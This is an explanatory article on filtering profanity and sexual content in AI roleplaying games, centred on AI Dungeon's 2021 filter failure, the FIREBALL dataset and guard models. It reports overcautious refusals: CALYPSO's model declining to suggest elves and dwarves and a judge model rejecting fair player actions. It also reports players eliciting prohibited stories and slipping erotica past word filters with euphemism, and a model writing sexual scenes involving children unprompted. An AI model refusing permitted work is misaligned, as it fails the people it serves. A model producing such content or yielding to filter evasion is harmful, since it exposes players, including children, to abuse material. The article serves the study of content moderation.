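# Filtering profanity and sexual content in AI roleplaying games: filters after generation and restrictions in the model

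## How language models write roleplaying games, and where restrictions can go

In a roleplaying game, each player takes the part of a character in a story and decides what that character says and does. In Dungeons & Dragons, the best-known example, a group traditionally sits around a table and plays mostly by talking. One player, the Dungeon Master (called the game master in other games), describes the world, speaks for every character the other players do not control, and rules on what happens. If a player says that her archer shoots at a wolf, she rolls a die and adds a number for the archer's skill, and the arrow hits if the total is high enough. The Dungeon Master then improvises a description of the hit. A sensible Dungeon Master chooses words to suit the players, and may include gore and swearing for adults but would leave them out for ten-year-olds.

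Developers now use language models to write parts of roleplaying games. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction, one short piece of text (a token) at a time. Unlike a fixed script, it can answer anything a player types. But each answer is new, so nobody at the game company has read it beforehand, and players, who may be children, sometimes get profane or sexual text.

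Games differ in how much of the game master's job the model takes over. In AI Dungeon, the model narrates the whole story. The Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). The survey *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) lists it among the first notable text adventures of this kind, and notes that an automated game master makes solo play possible. Solo play is convenient, but it removes the other people who might object to where a story is going. The system in *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a tabletop game. It invents a plot, runs fights with dice and chooses the enemies' tactics.

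In Fortnite, the model generates dialogue for one character at a time. People who build their own games inside Fortnite have been able to publish them with unscripted, talking non-player characters (characters controlled by the game) since 30 July 2026, the date set in Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). The creator describes who the character is and what it knows, and the model generates the lines.

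A more cautious arrangement keeps a human Dungeon Master in charge. In *CALYPSO*, Zhu, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave a community of 71 players a tool that suggested descriptions and tactics to whoever was running the game. Some Dungeon Masters read the suggestions out word for word, some borrowed a phrase, and some disagreed and wrote their own. In each case, a person saw the text before the players did. Other games avoid the problem by choosing among prewritten lines, although these can contain mild profanity too, according to a warning on the Epic Games Store page for the detective game *Interrogator 2*.

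### One turn through the system

In AI Dungeon, a player can enter something their character does or says, such as insulting a drunken guard, or write a piece of the story directly. The earliest place for a restriction is on this input, before the model has written anything. The game platform Roblox moderates both what players send to its models and what the models return, under the rules in its *Games with Generative AI*.

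CriticaLLM also checks the player's input, but to enforce the rules and the plot. A second model, which Berlaimont and colleagues call the judge, either passes the player's text to the narrating model or returns it with a reason for the refusal. It would stop a player from opening a chest on the far side of the room, for example. All nine experienced players who tested the system had an action rejected, and three doubted that the rejections were legitimate. A test of a rules check with nine volunteers cannot give an error rate for content filters, but it suggests that this sort of check easily gets in the way of people who are mostly playing fairly.

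Next the software assembles the instructions and the story so far into the context, which the model reads before writing the next passage. Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* gives the order in AI Dungeon: general instructions, the essentials of the plot, notes on relevant characters and places, a summary, retrieved memories, the recent story, a note on style and the player's last action. The instructions, summary and other fixed parts may fill up to 70% of the context, and about half of the rest goes to the recent story. If the fixed parts reach that limit in a context of 4,000 tokens, the recent story gets about 600 tokens, or perhaps 450 words.

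When the fixed parts of the context do not all fit, Latitude's software trims the general instructions before the plot essentials, so a content rule at the end of a long set of instructions could be cut. The context also includes the model's own earlier passages as part of the recent story. Because the model predicts what comes next, it will tend to follow an explicit passage that gets through with more explicit text.

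Restrictions can go in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the game gives the model and the player does not see. Roblox tells its own models to keep to an all-ages rating, whatever the game's rating, except that weapons are allowed in games labelled for mild violence or above. AI Dungeon's nearest equivalent is a field called AI Instructions. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* explains that players can fill in and change this field, so a restriction placed there binds only players who want it. In Fortnite, the creator's description of the character serves much the same purpose, so Epic regulates the creators. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) prohibits characters that simulate a date or romantic partner, with penalties up to an account ban.

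Then the model writes the guard's reply. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model-level control is any restriction that shifts those probabilities away from unsuitable text. Developers can apply one through the training data, the training itself, steering during generation or standing instructions. Instructions are the weakest of these because they don't change the model and only add text to a context that also contains the player's text. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, does change the model.

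Which of these methods a game company can use depends partly on who runs the model. A company that rents a model from another firm can rewrite the instructions and add filters, but it usually has less freedom to retrain the model. Epic Games' characters ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in April 2026. *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, Epic's undated guide for creators, says the company uses models that it hosts itself.

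A restriction that someone else trained into a model can also take effect where a game's designers don't want it. The model behind CALYPSO sometimes refused to suggest Dungeons & Dragons races, such as elves and dwarves, probably because the model's developers had trained it to avoid real-world racial bias. Zhu and colleagues describe such refusals as infrequent.

A post-hoc filter checks the model's reply before the player sees it and leaves the model unchanged. The filter may be a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a program that scores text for a category such as sexual content. With a classifier, the developer sets a threshold and the filter blocks any text that scores above it. The filter may also be a guard model, a language model that classifies text by checking it against a written policy.

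Each can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acceptable text that the filter wrongly blocks, such as the guard's threat to have the character's head in a game that permits fighting talk. A false negative is unacceptable text that the filter lets through, such as an obscene remark from the guard that reaches a child. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives and adds false positives.

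The last step where a restriction can apply is when the game displays the text. Roblox does not show players text that breaks its rules. When AI Dungeon's model cannot produce a reply within its boundaries, Latitude shows the player a message and suggests ways to continue the story. If a reply does appear, the player can undo it, edit it or ask for another. A Fortnite player can report the character, which sends Epic a text log of the conversation. By then the player has already encountered the reply, but Epic can use the log to improve its safeguards.

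A restriction can also apply before the first turn. Roblox bars everyone under 18 from games built around open-ended conversation with an AI character and from games in which the AI remembers a player between sessions. Epic lets parents decide whether a child may talk to AI characters at all.

### Kinds of content

These restrictions catch several kinds of content, which pose different problems. Profanity is largely a matter of particular words. Violence is normal in a game about fighting monsters, so the question is usually how graphic it gets. Sexual content between adults can be explicit without any rude words, and whether it is acceptable depends mostly on who is playing. Identifying sexual content involving minors depends on the characters' ages, which a story may state, imply or leave vague.

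Most games adjust their limits on profanity, violence and adult sexual content to suit their audience. AI Dungeon's Moderate setting reduces some sexual, hateful and violent text, while its Mature setting does not limit mature or violent text and requires players to confirm that they are 18 or older. Friends & Fables, another AI tabletop game, allows violence and sex in worlds its users publish as long as they are not the whole point, according to its *Content Guidelines & Moderation for Public Content*. It bans explicit sexual images from published worlds and does not moderate private campaigns.

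Developers ban sexual content involving minors for everyone. AI Dungeon has a separate filter for it that still operates at the Mature setting, though Latitude concedes in *What are the AI Safety Settings?* that this filter is "not always 100% accurate". In its *Community Guidelines*, Latitude also bans mature content about anyone under 18, "fictional or otherwise", from published stories. Letting through a sexual scene with a child is far worse than letting through a swear word in a game for teenagers, so a single filter threshold for both would make little sense.

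### The FIREBALL paper

Research on these games has often treated filtering profanity and sexual content as a side issue. *FIREBALL* (Zhu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), from the same group as CALYPSO, presents records of nearly 25,000 sessions of Dungeons & Dragons. The players, who had consented, posted messages on the chat service Discord, where a program called Avrae rolled the dice and tracked each character's health. The records contain about eight million messages and the exact state of the fight at each moment.

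The researchers wanted, in part, to teach a model to narrate combat. If a cleric swings her mace at a sea hag and misses, the model should describe a miss. They fine-tuned four copies of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 20,000 examples of what players had written after such actions, and gave each copy different information. One received only the last five chat messages, while the copy given the most information also received the result of the action and the condition of everyone in the fight. Experienced players judged that 55% of the narrations from the copy with the most information made sense, compared with 36% from the copy given only the chat and 54% of those the human players had written.

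In their Limitations section, Zhu and colleagues write that the models do not account for profanity or sensitive topics, and that "these were filtered out post-hoc". They explain that people of all ages play the game, its descriptions are often violent or profane, and unfiltered text may not suit young players. They also note that people had used language models to generate sexual content in earlier roleplaying games, citing an October 2021 article in The Register.

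FIREBALL mentions the filter only in that one sentence. Its nine appendices cover character sheets, event logs, prompts, the rating form and significance tests, but none gives a filtering method, a threshold or an error rate. Zhu and colleagues' public repository for the data does not mention a profanity filter either. It is therefore unclear whether they used a word list or a classifier, how much text they removed, and whether the raters saw narrations before or after filtering. These omissions are understandable in a paper about something else, but they mean that FIREBALL shows only that researchers used a filter and gives no evidence of how well filtering works.

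Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned models picked up the habits of the players whose messages they learned from. Players tend to narrate a blow when it kills, so the models often announced the death of monsters that were still alive. Players also decide what their own characters say and do, so the models did this for them, and several raters disliked having those choices made for them. Swearing in the training messages would presumably carry over in the same way, so a filter might have had profanity to remove, though Zhu and colleagues did not measure this.

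*Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025) uses the dataset to test newer models on turning players' words into game commands, a task that leaves much less room for obscenity than narration does.

### Four positions

People who want games to restrict unsuitable text disagree about where to do it. Some would let the model write freely and filter its output, because developers can inspect and adjust a separate filter without changing the model. Others would build the restriction into the model, so that it rarely produces unsuitable text and fewer stories break off halfway. Another approach is to separate players by age, so that adults' stories don't have to be suitable for children. Some would let players set their own limits, arguing that people who are content with a story need no protection from it.

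A developer can combine these methods, as Roblox does by instructing its model, filtering the output and keeping children out of some games. How much to rely on each depends largely on whether filters and trained models can distinguish acceptable stories from unacceptable ones, and whether a restriction still works when a player tries to get around it.

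## AI Dungeon: sexual content, a rushed filter and its failure, 2019–2021

In April 2021 Latitude added a new filter to AI Dungeon, a game that more than a million people had already played with few restrictions. The filter was meant only to stop sexual content involving minors, and few players objected to that, but it failed badly. Latitude had built it in a hurry, and some of the text it had to catch came from the model rather than the players.

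### Sexual text from the first weeks

Nick Walton, then a student in Utah, built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019 with a small version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Its stories barely made sense. In November OpenAI released the full-sized GPT-2, and Walton fine-tuned it on text he had scraped from ChooseYourStory, a website of stories in which the reader picks what happens next. The essay *2019*, part of a series on the history of text games, describes the result as far more coherent. Players could now type anything. The game had 100,000 players within a week and a million by February 2020.

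Some players soon found that the model wrote sex scenes fluently, and were delighted. Others got sex scenes they had not asked for. WIRED reported that the story could turn sexual when players tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Within days of the launch, Walton wrote on Reddit that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and that the company was working on a filter. From the early months, players also reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. These complaints were about GPT-2, so the content problems began before GPT-3 arrived in 2020, although Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates them to its arrival.

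Latitude's first remedy was a "safe mode" that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. It didn't catch sexual scenes that avoided those words, and some players noticed that the erotic writing improved because the text that got through used more analogies and euphemisms. For a time in 2020, Latitude also experimented with a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect" and left the rest of the scene unchanged, but the company dropped it.

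By early 2021 safe mode was on by default, and players had to switch it off to get adult material. A reporter for Utah Business switched it off, began a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom, and found that it quickly became extremely graphic.

### GPT-3 without OpenAI's filters

In July 2020 Latitude gave paying players a version of the game, called Dragon, that ran on OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. Latitude had been able to download GPT-2 and use it however it liked. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, and Latitude paid to send it text and get a continuation back, so OpenAI could set conditions. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but, according to WIRED, did not require Latitude to do so. OpenAI also used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what the technology could do.

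The two companies also adapted the model to the game. In the post announcing Dragon for Latitude's *AI Dungeon*, Walton described several weeks of work with OpenAI that included "fine-tuning on AI Dungeon data". On 2 August, Walton (2020) warned people using the game to try out GPT-3 that it was a poor test of the model in general, partly because Latitude had fine-tuned the model "on a specific dataset". He did not describe the dataset in either place.

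Latitude was relaxed about what players wrote. Asked who held the rights to the stories, Walton told Publishers Weekly (2020) that "people have the right to do anything they want with their stories". In February 2021 he told Utah Business that the company was less interested in clamping down than in helping players avoid content they did not want, but admitted that it had not worked out how. He explained that the developer of an ordinary game starts with nothing and has to program each possibility, whereas with a language model everything is possible at the start and the developer has to find ways to constrain it.

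### Latitude's choice of filters

OpenAI and Latitude disagree about who first raised the problem. Latitude wrote in *OpenAI and Filters* (2023) that it became aware in early 2021 of players publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and that it began the conversation with OpenAI. OpenAI told WIRED that it discovered the problem itself in April, when a new monitoring system showed some players typing words that led the game to write such stories, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude describes published stories and OpenAI was monitoring what passed through its model.

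OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit this material. Latitude says it agreed with the rule but had to either write its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked subjects such as sex and fantasy violence. A filter that blocks fantasy violence is close to useless in a game about fighting monsters. Latitude decided to write its own, and says there was a real risk that the game would otherwise have to shut down.

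By 7 May, less than two weeks after Latitude's filter appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson had told WIRED that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

### The test of 26 April

Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April 2021 without announcing it. Players began to see a message that the AI didn't know what to say, and tried to work out from one another's stories what triggered it. The next day Latitude published a post explaining that the filter was a test targeting sexual content involving minors. It promised to keep supporting adult material, including consensual sex, violence and profanity.

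That promise made filtering harder. Latitude's filter had to allow a great deal of sexual writing about adults and block the same kind of writing about children, in stories that might never state an age. Blocking all sexual text would not have required determining the characters' ages.

The filter's mistakes quickly became notorious. Players could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. TechSpot (2021) reported that the filter had flagged a question about a British boy in a green jacket. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player said that a swear word had set off the filter in a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and that in another story the game would not let a mother hug her children goodbye before work. Walton told Vice that these flags were errors. Vice also found screenshots of text that the filter should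 have stopped but did not.

Latitude called the filter an automated system and never published how it worked. Techdirt describes it as a blocklist. The errors look like those of a program that matches words regardless of what they refer to, since such a program would treat "8-year-old" the same way before "laptop" as before "child". The mother's goodbye would also fit if the filter flagged "kids" and "hugging" when they appeared together. But this is a guess from a handful of examples, and a poorly trained classifier could make similar mistakes.

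How often the filter was wrong is also unclear. Screen Rant (2021) judged that it seemed to mostly work and that false flags seemed to be the exception. Latitude later conceded that there were so many false positives that even players who understood the policy had trouble writing stories. Both could be right in a game of this size. In four days that April, players started 343,000 adventures containing 12 million actions, or about three million a day, counting the model's passages as well as the players' own. A filter that checked every action and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have given Latitude, which had 20 employees, about 3,000 false alarms a day.

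### Automatic bans and the reading of private stories

A false alarm could get a player banned as well as block a sentence, because the first version of the system banned people automatically. Latitude admits that some of these bans were mistakes.

Staff also read stories that players had never published. Latitude said on Discord, according to Vice, that an employee would stop reading if the filter had flagged a story wrongly. If the flag looked correct, the employee might read the same player's other stories for further signs of prohibited use. Walton said this happened in "very few cases" and that a developer was checking the automated system's accuracy. Latitude later said it had to review stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy.

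Most of the anger was about strangers reading private stories. The players who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude had to moderate content, but objected that a private story was more like a diary than a post on a social network, and that a program prone to absurd mistakes determined which ones strangers would read. One man had used the game to explore sexual fantasies that his wife did not share. A player who had experienced sexual assault as a child used it to work through those experiences, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene at will. This player said the new policy was like learning that "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

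Another objection was that the restrictions might keep expanding. A player quoted by Utah Business thought almost everyone could accept a ban on underage content, but found it hard to invest in the product when more rules might follow. The worry had some basis, because OpenAI's own filters already went well beyond that ban.

Latitude had a reason to read flagged stories, because it couldn't correct the filter unless someone read the text to judge which decisions were wrong. But players could do that themselves. Latitude said at the time that it was working on a way for users to report false positives, which would have let them choose which passages to show. If that had existed on the first day, staff would have had less reason to open stories uninvited to improve the filter, though it would not have helped them find people who were deliberately breaking the rule.

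Players cancelled subscriptions and tried to lower the game's ratings. Its score on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. An unofficial Discord server became so busy that its moderators effectively closed it so they could sleep. A rival called NovelAI planned to use a model outside OpenAI's control. More than 6,000 people joined its server within days, before it had a test version to offer.

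On 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, the person was a contractor at Taskup, a firm that was labelling data for OpenAI. The contractor's job was to help OpenAI identify written sexual content involving children, and OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, though that information never became public. The incident suggests that better automated filters would not have fully answered the players' objection, because people usually have to read and label many examples before a classifier can learn from them.

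Latitude stopped reviewing stories by hand in August 2021, and Latitude now says that it never moderates unpublished content.

### An estimate from exposed stories

That spring, players' privacy was also at risk from a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, including unpublished ones. A security researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps found the flaw and reported it to Latitude on 19 April. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms the researcher's access and says that, to the company's knowledge, nobody else exploited the flaw. Gizmodo Australia (2021) reported that Latitude took nearly six months to tell players about it publicly. The exposed data included usernames but no passwords or email addresses.

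The researcher published *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) two days after the filter appeared. The report estimated how much of the game's content was sexual. This is still the only such estimate, since Latitude declined to give WIRED a figure.

AetherDevSecOps began with the 343,000 adventures that players had created between 15 and 19 April, and removed multiplayer games, copied adventures and anything beyond a user's fifth adventure. That left 188,000 adventures. The researcher then discarded their opening prompts and everything the model had written, leaving 3.9 million player inputs. Using a list of words, the researcher marked an adventure as explicit if it contained at least one word with only a sexual use, and as not safe for work if it contained a more ambiguous one. By this method, 31.4% of the adventures were explicit and 46.3% were not safe for work,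 including the explicit ones.

AetherDevSecOps considered these percentages lower bounds because the word list was not exhaustive, but the method could also overcount. Adventures in the sample had about 21 player inputs on average, and a single ambiguous word in any input put the whole adventure in the larger group. Vice therefore overstated the findings when its opening summary said that roughly half of the game's content was porn. The researcher also overstated them by saying that almost half of the user base was involved, because the study counted adventures, and one person could contribute up to five.

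More importantly, the estimate doesn't measure how much sexual text the model produced unprompted, since the researcher had removed the model's side of every story. It is also an imprecise measure of what players wanted, because someone who typed an explicit word to object to a scene, or to go along with a turn the model had taken, counted the same as someone who had asked for the scene at the start. The researcher also didn't estimate how many stories involved minors, which was the only thing Latitude's filter was supposed to stop. The figures do show that sexual stories were a large part of ordinary play, so a filter that confused adult scenes with prohibited ones was bound to affect a lot of people.

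### Unsafe text in the training data

By June 2021, according to Screen Rant, while Latitude was banning players, members of the community were suggesting that the inappropriate stories came from the human-written narratives Latitude had used to train the model, rather than from anything later players had done. Innocuous scenes with child characters had turned sexual without players prompting it.

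Latitude eventually agreed, writing in 2023 that players had found unsafe text in its fine-tuning data and that it should have screened that data better. It removed the text and trained a new model, but later found that the OpenAI model it had fine-tuned also contained unsafe data. The game therefore kept producing prohibited text, and Latitude sometimes banned people "for content they didn't write".

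If enough of a model's training stories drift from an ordinary scene into a sexual one, the model becomes more likely to continue a player's ordinary scene that way. Fine-tuning on even a small set of texts can have a strong effect of this kind. According to the essay *2019*, writers at ChooseYourStory noticed their characters' names turning up suspiciously often in AI Dungeon. Plot habits are harder to trace than names, but they probably carried over in the same way, much as the FIREBALL models picked up their players' habit of announcing deaths. This does not show that the unsafe passages came from ChooseYourStory. Latitude has not named their source, and the "AI Dungeon data" behind the GPT-3 version may have included other texts.

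The bans likely happened because the context includes the model's own earlier passages, so a filter that reads the whole request will find prohibited text no matter who wrote it. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's study said that players were banned automatically when they resubmitted the AI's own output. Nobody has confirmed the comment, but it fits Latitude's admission. A fairer system would have recorded who wrote each passage and checked the model's text before adding it to the story.

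Accounts differ on whom to blame. AI Incident Database's *Incident 402* records the case as players manipulating the game, while TechSpot thought that deliberate attempts were the smaller part of it. There is good evidence for both explanations. OpenAI's monitoring caught players typing words that led to such stories, and Latitude had already banned people it found doing so. The complaints from December 2019, the Utah Business reporter's princess and Latitude's own admission are evidence that the game also produced such content when players had not sought it. Nobody has published a count of either. Many stories must also have fallen in between, with a player hinting at romance and the model supplying far more detail than the hint called for.

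In the FIREBALL paper, Zhu and colleagues write that sexual content in roleplaying games like this would require age restrictions and content warnings. Those measures suit a game whose adult players ask for adult stories, but they would not have helped an adult who lost an account because the game produced prohibited text they had not asked for.

### The August arrangement

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a compromise with OpenAI in a statement that Techdirt quotes. Until then, a player whose text triggered OpenAI's filter could not continue. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI's filter still checked requests, but the software sent flagged ones to one of Latitude's own models, which wrote the next passage.

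This made false positives much less disruptive. If the filter flagged a mention of an 8-year-old laptop, the player would get a slower reply from a different model but could continue the story. Latitude acknowledged the loss of speed but expected fewer incorrect flags, and players were no longer bound by OpenAI's objections to subjects that Latitude allowed.

The compromise addressed OpenAI's concern about what its technology was writing by keeping flagged stories away from its model, but it did less to solve the original problem. Requests that really were for prohibited content also went to Latitude's model, and Latitude's own rules and filters determined whether players got that content. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier, and said in 2023 that players rarely had trouble with its filters any more.

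### What can be learned from one case

If Latitude is right about that, haste explains a good part of the failure, and AI Dungeon in 2021 is a poor guide to what a carefully tested filter can do. The evidence from the time doesn't show whether Latitude is right. It is largely screenshots from angry players, who had no reason to post examples of the filter working, and nobody recorded how many acceptable passages it blocked or how many prohibited ones it missed. The fall in the app's rating doesn't measure the filter's errors either, because players learned about the filter, the reading of private stories and the data exposure within a few days, and any of these could have driven them away.

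The case is better evidence about models. It shows that a game can write prohibited text for players who did not ask for it, so rules aimed only at players' behaviour cannot be enough. Latitude's retraining also suggests that a company that cleans its own fine-tuning data may still be left with whatever its supplier's model has learned, though nobody can tell how much the cleaning helped without counts from before and after.

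Latitude describes removing unsafe text from the data and training a new model, but mentions no training to steer the model away from such scenes. The GPT-3 of 2021 would continue almost any story, whereas two years later the model behind CALYPSO sometimes refused even to suggest elves and dwarves. AI Dungeon's troubles are therefore evidence against training on carelessly chosen data, but provide little evidence about how well restrictions work when developers deliberately train them into a model.

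## The case for filtering the text after it is generated

People who favour filtering think a studio should let the model write freely and withhold whatever doesn't suit the player. They can attribute much of the 2021 failure to haste.

The biggest advantage is that one model can serve every audience. A twelve-year-old and an adult can play the same game with the same model, and the studio only has to apply a stricter filter to the child's story. If the studio trained the restriction into the model instead, it would need a second model for adults or have to give them stories written for children.

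A filter is also quick to change. If players find a tavern keeper using an obscenity that the filter misses, a developer can add the word to a list, and the change takes effect within minutes. Retraining the model takes longer, and somebody then has to check that it hasn't made the tavern keeper's other lines worse.

A filter needs only the text, so it works on models that the studio rents and cannot retrain. Studios that use open models, which anyone can download and run, have even more reason to want a filter, because they have to find their own safety mechanisms. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most rented models come with some, such as filters on input and output.

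Studios can also measure how often a filter makes mistakes. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a review of research on such characters, notes that commercial games need predictable content review, but a model's output varies each time, and studios cannot guarantee a content rating for a model that can say almost anything. Filtering doesn't provide a guarantee either, but a word list or a classifier gives the same result whenever it receives the same passage. A studio can therefore have people label several thousand passages, run the filter on them, and count how many it wrongly blocks and how many it wrongly allows. During play, the software can log each score and what happened next.

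A model's refusals are harder to count than a filter's blocks. Latitude tells AI Dungeon players that a pop-up about unsupported content comes from its filter, while a line in the story such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" comes from the model. The company could count the pop-ups exactly, but it would have to search players' stories to find the model's refusals.

### Word lists

The simplest kind of filter is a word list. The software searches the text for the listed words and either removes them or blocks the passage. In *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, Hua and Raley (2023) describe a function in an early public version of AI Dungeon's code that replaced 114 words in the model's output with asterisks, unless the player had turned the censoring off. They thought the selection of words was rather arbitrary, since it left out "goddamned".

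A filter can look for a listed word on its own or for the same run of letters anywhere in the text. The second method, called substring matching, catches compounds that nobody thought to list. WordFilter, which the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for automated Twitter accounts, uses it. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, notes that WordFilter also blocks "snigger", "homology" and the English town of Scunthorpe, because each contains an offensive word. This is known as the Scunthorpe problem, and it would be a nuisance in a fantasy game, where a list containing "ass" would block the word "assassin" and one containing "cock" would block "cockatrice", a monster in Dungeons & Dragons.

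Matching only whole words avoids these mistakes, but then "pen1s" gets through. Making the list longer doesn't solve the problem either. In 2016, Coca-Cola let the public add captions to animated pictures and used a long list of blocked words to protect its brand. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the filter and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Hua and Raley describe a website that used GPT-2 to invent words and had a list of more than five million forbidden words and phrases. The list included "and guards", yet the site still produced "bastardistic".

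Studios also need to know what a word list was designed to block. WordFilter has only about 70 entries and omits most ordinary swearing, because Kazemi wanted to prevent accidental hate speech and didn't mind vulgarity. A studio that used it for a children's game would let through much of the language parents complain about.

Even a perfect list of banned words would not recognise meaning. It can flag "prick" in a story where a princess may prick her finger on a spindle, and miss a sexual scene written entirely in polite words. Lists therefore catch profanity reasonably well but are poor at catching sexual content.

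Niantic Spatial, whose game Peridot lets players raise virtual pets, has reported a small trial of replacing a word list with a language model. The trial concerned text typed by players, but the difficulty was much the same as with generated text. According to the company's *About F$%*ing Time!*, it first used a list of more than 2,000 words with substring matching, so an entry such as "strip" would also block "stripes". Players hated the filter, and new insults still got through. The developers then told Llama 2, a Meta model that already ran other parts of the game, to answer T if a text contained anything profane or inappropriate and F if it did not.

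Llama 2 flagged about 60% of the words on the old list, but this figure is hard to interpret because some of the remaining words may have been harmless ones that never belonged there. The model was right 85% of the time on a collection of the old filter's mistakes, which players had helped to compile. The old filter would have scored close to zero on that collection, so the 85% isn't a fair comparison between the two. Niantic Spatial doesn't say how many of the model's mistakes were false positives. The trial is decent evidence that a language model can fix the worst errors of a crude list, but it is little evidence of how well one would check a page of story.

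### Classifiers and guard models

A classifier can catch a sexual scene that contains no rude words because it learns from whole passages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people label thousands of passages as acceptable or unacceptable under a policy and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The developer of a fantasy game might then set a lenient threshold for violence and a strict one for sexual content.

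The classifier learns the rule from labels and doesn't receive the written policy. A studio can change the threshold in minutes, but it needs new labels and more training to change the rule itself, such as what counts as sexual content.

A guard model avoids this by taking both the policy and the passage as input. *Moderation & Safety*, an online lesson on building games with language models, demonstrates this with Meta's Llama Guard 2. The lesson's "safe" policy prohibits violence and hate, sexual content, self-harm, profanity and controlled substances. Its "moderate" policy, for teenagers, drops the bans on profanity and controlled substances, and its "mature" policy prohibits only sexual content. Llama Guard classifies the text "Kill the troll" as "unsafe" under the safe and moderate policies and "safe" under the mature one.

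The answer changed without any retraining. But few people would buy a fantasy game that doesn't let teenagers kill trolls, so the example also shows how much the result depends on the policy's wording. A usable policy for teenagers would have to distinguish ordinary fighting from gore and from hatred.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can download, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. If it blocks a sword fight, the developer can read the reasoning and revise the policy it applied. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides six ready-made policies, including ones for graphic sexual content, graphic violence and "romantic or violent roleplay". OpenAI calls them a starting point and urges developers to adapt them. A studio would need to adapt the roleplay policy with particular care, since its players come mostly for violent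 roleplay.

Policies written in plain language don't guarantee correct decisions. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports a test that applied several policies to each text and counted a case as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher, because one wrong label makes the whole case count as wrong. For example, a model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time would get all five right in about 47% of cases, if its errors were independent. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. For a stable category such as explicit sex, a studio with plenty of labelled stories may be better off with a classifier.

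Some guard models from 2026 are much smaller and combine a written rule with a score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with about 120 billion in the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer supplies an instruction on how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content contain sexually explicit material?", and the passage. The model then assigns one number, z_yes, to "yes" as the next token and another, z_no, to "no". The software converts these into a score s between 0 and 1:

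s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score is 0.5, the default threshold, if the two numbers are equal, and about 0.73 if the number for "yes" is higher by one. A studio can therefore adjust both the question and the threshold.

The model's developers trained it on the same passages with different questions so that it would not answer "yes" to everything unpleasant. For example, a passage about burning down a house with people asleep inside should get a "yes" when the question is about physical violence and a "no" when it is about another kind of harm. The distinction matters for roleplaying games, which may allow a bloody murder but not a sex scene.

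On a test with categories designed separately from those in its training, the model reached an F1 score of 91.3%. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were unsuitable with the share of unsuitable texts that the model caught. But another language model had written the test passages to fit the categories, so they probably fit more neatly than real stories would.

Asking one question at a time can also take a lot of computation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes running Shieldstral ten times on every social media post, once for each kind of harm.

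A flexible filter also needs a complete policy. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model of this type, notes that the model may label a risk safe if the policy doesn't cover it. For example, if a studio writes a careful rule about sex but forgets drugs, the filter may let drug content through.

Studios must also decide how much of the story to check at once. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that sexual content in players' chat often appeared as fragments and euphemisms and built up over several messages, which makes it hard for real-time checks to catch. A model's stories can escalate just as gradually, even without the intent to evade a filter that some players have. A filter that checks the last few turns along with the new passage is more likely to catch this, but it has more text to process and could block a harmless new passage because of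 an older one.

### What happens after a block

When a filter finds something, the software can mask it, rewrite it, refuse to continue or ask the model for another passage.

Masking replaces the offending word with symbols, as early versions of AI Dungeon did. It works for a single swear word, although most readers can guess the word. Masking a sexual scene is useless because the software would have to cover most of the page.

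Rewriting keeps the sentence readable. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* describes how Roblox uses a model to edit messages between players. "Hurry TF up!", which would once have appeared as "####", becomes "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat is told that the wording has changed. Techdirt worries that governments or companies could use the same technique to quietly alter what people say online. That objection is much weaker when the game's own model wrote the line, because the software is not changing a person's words. In practice, the edit may change the story, as it did when Latitude's software turned "rape" into "respect", and the rewritten passage needs a second check.

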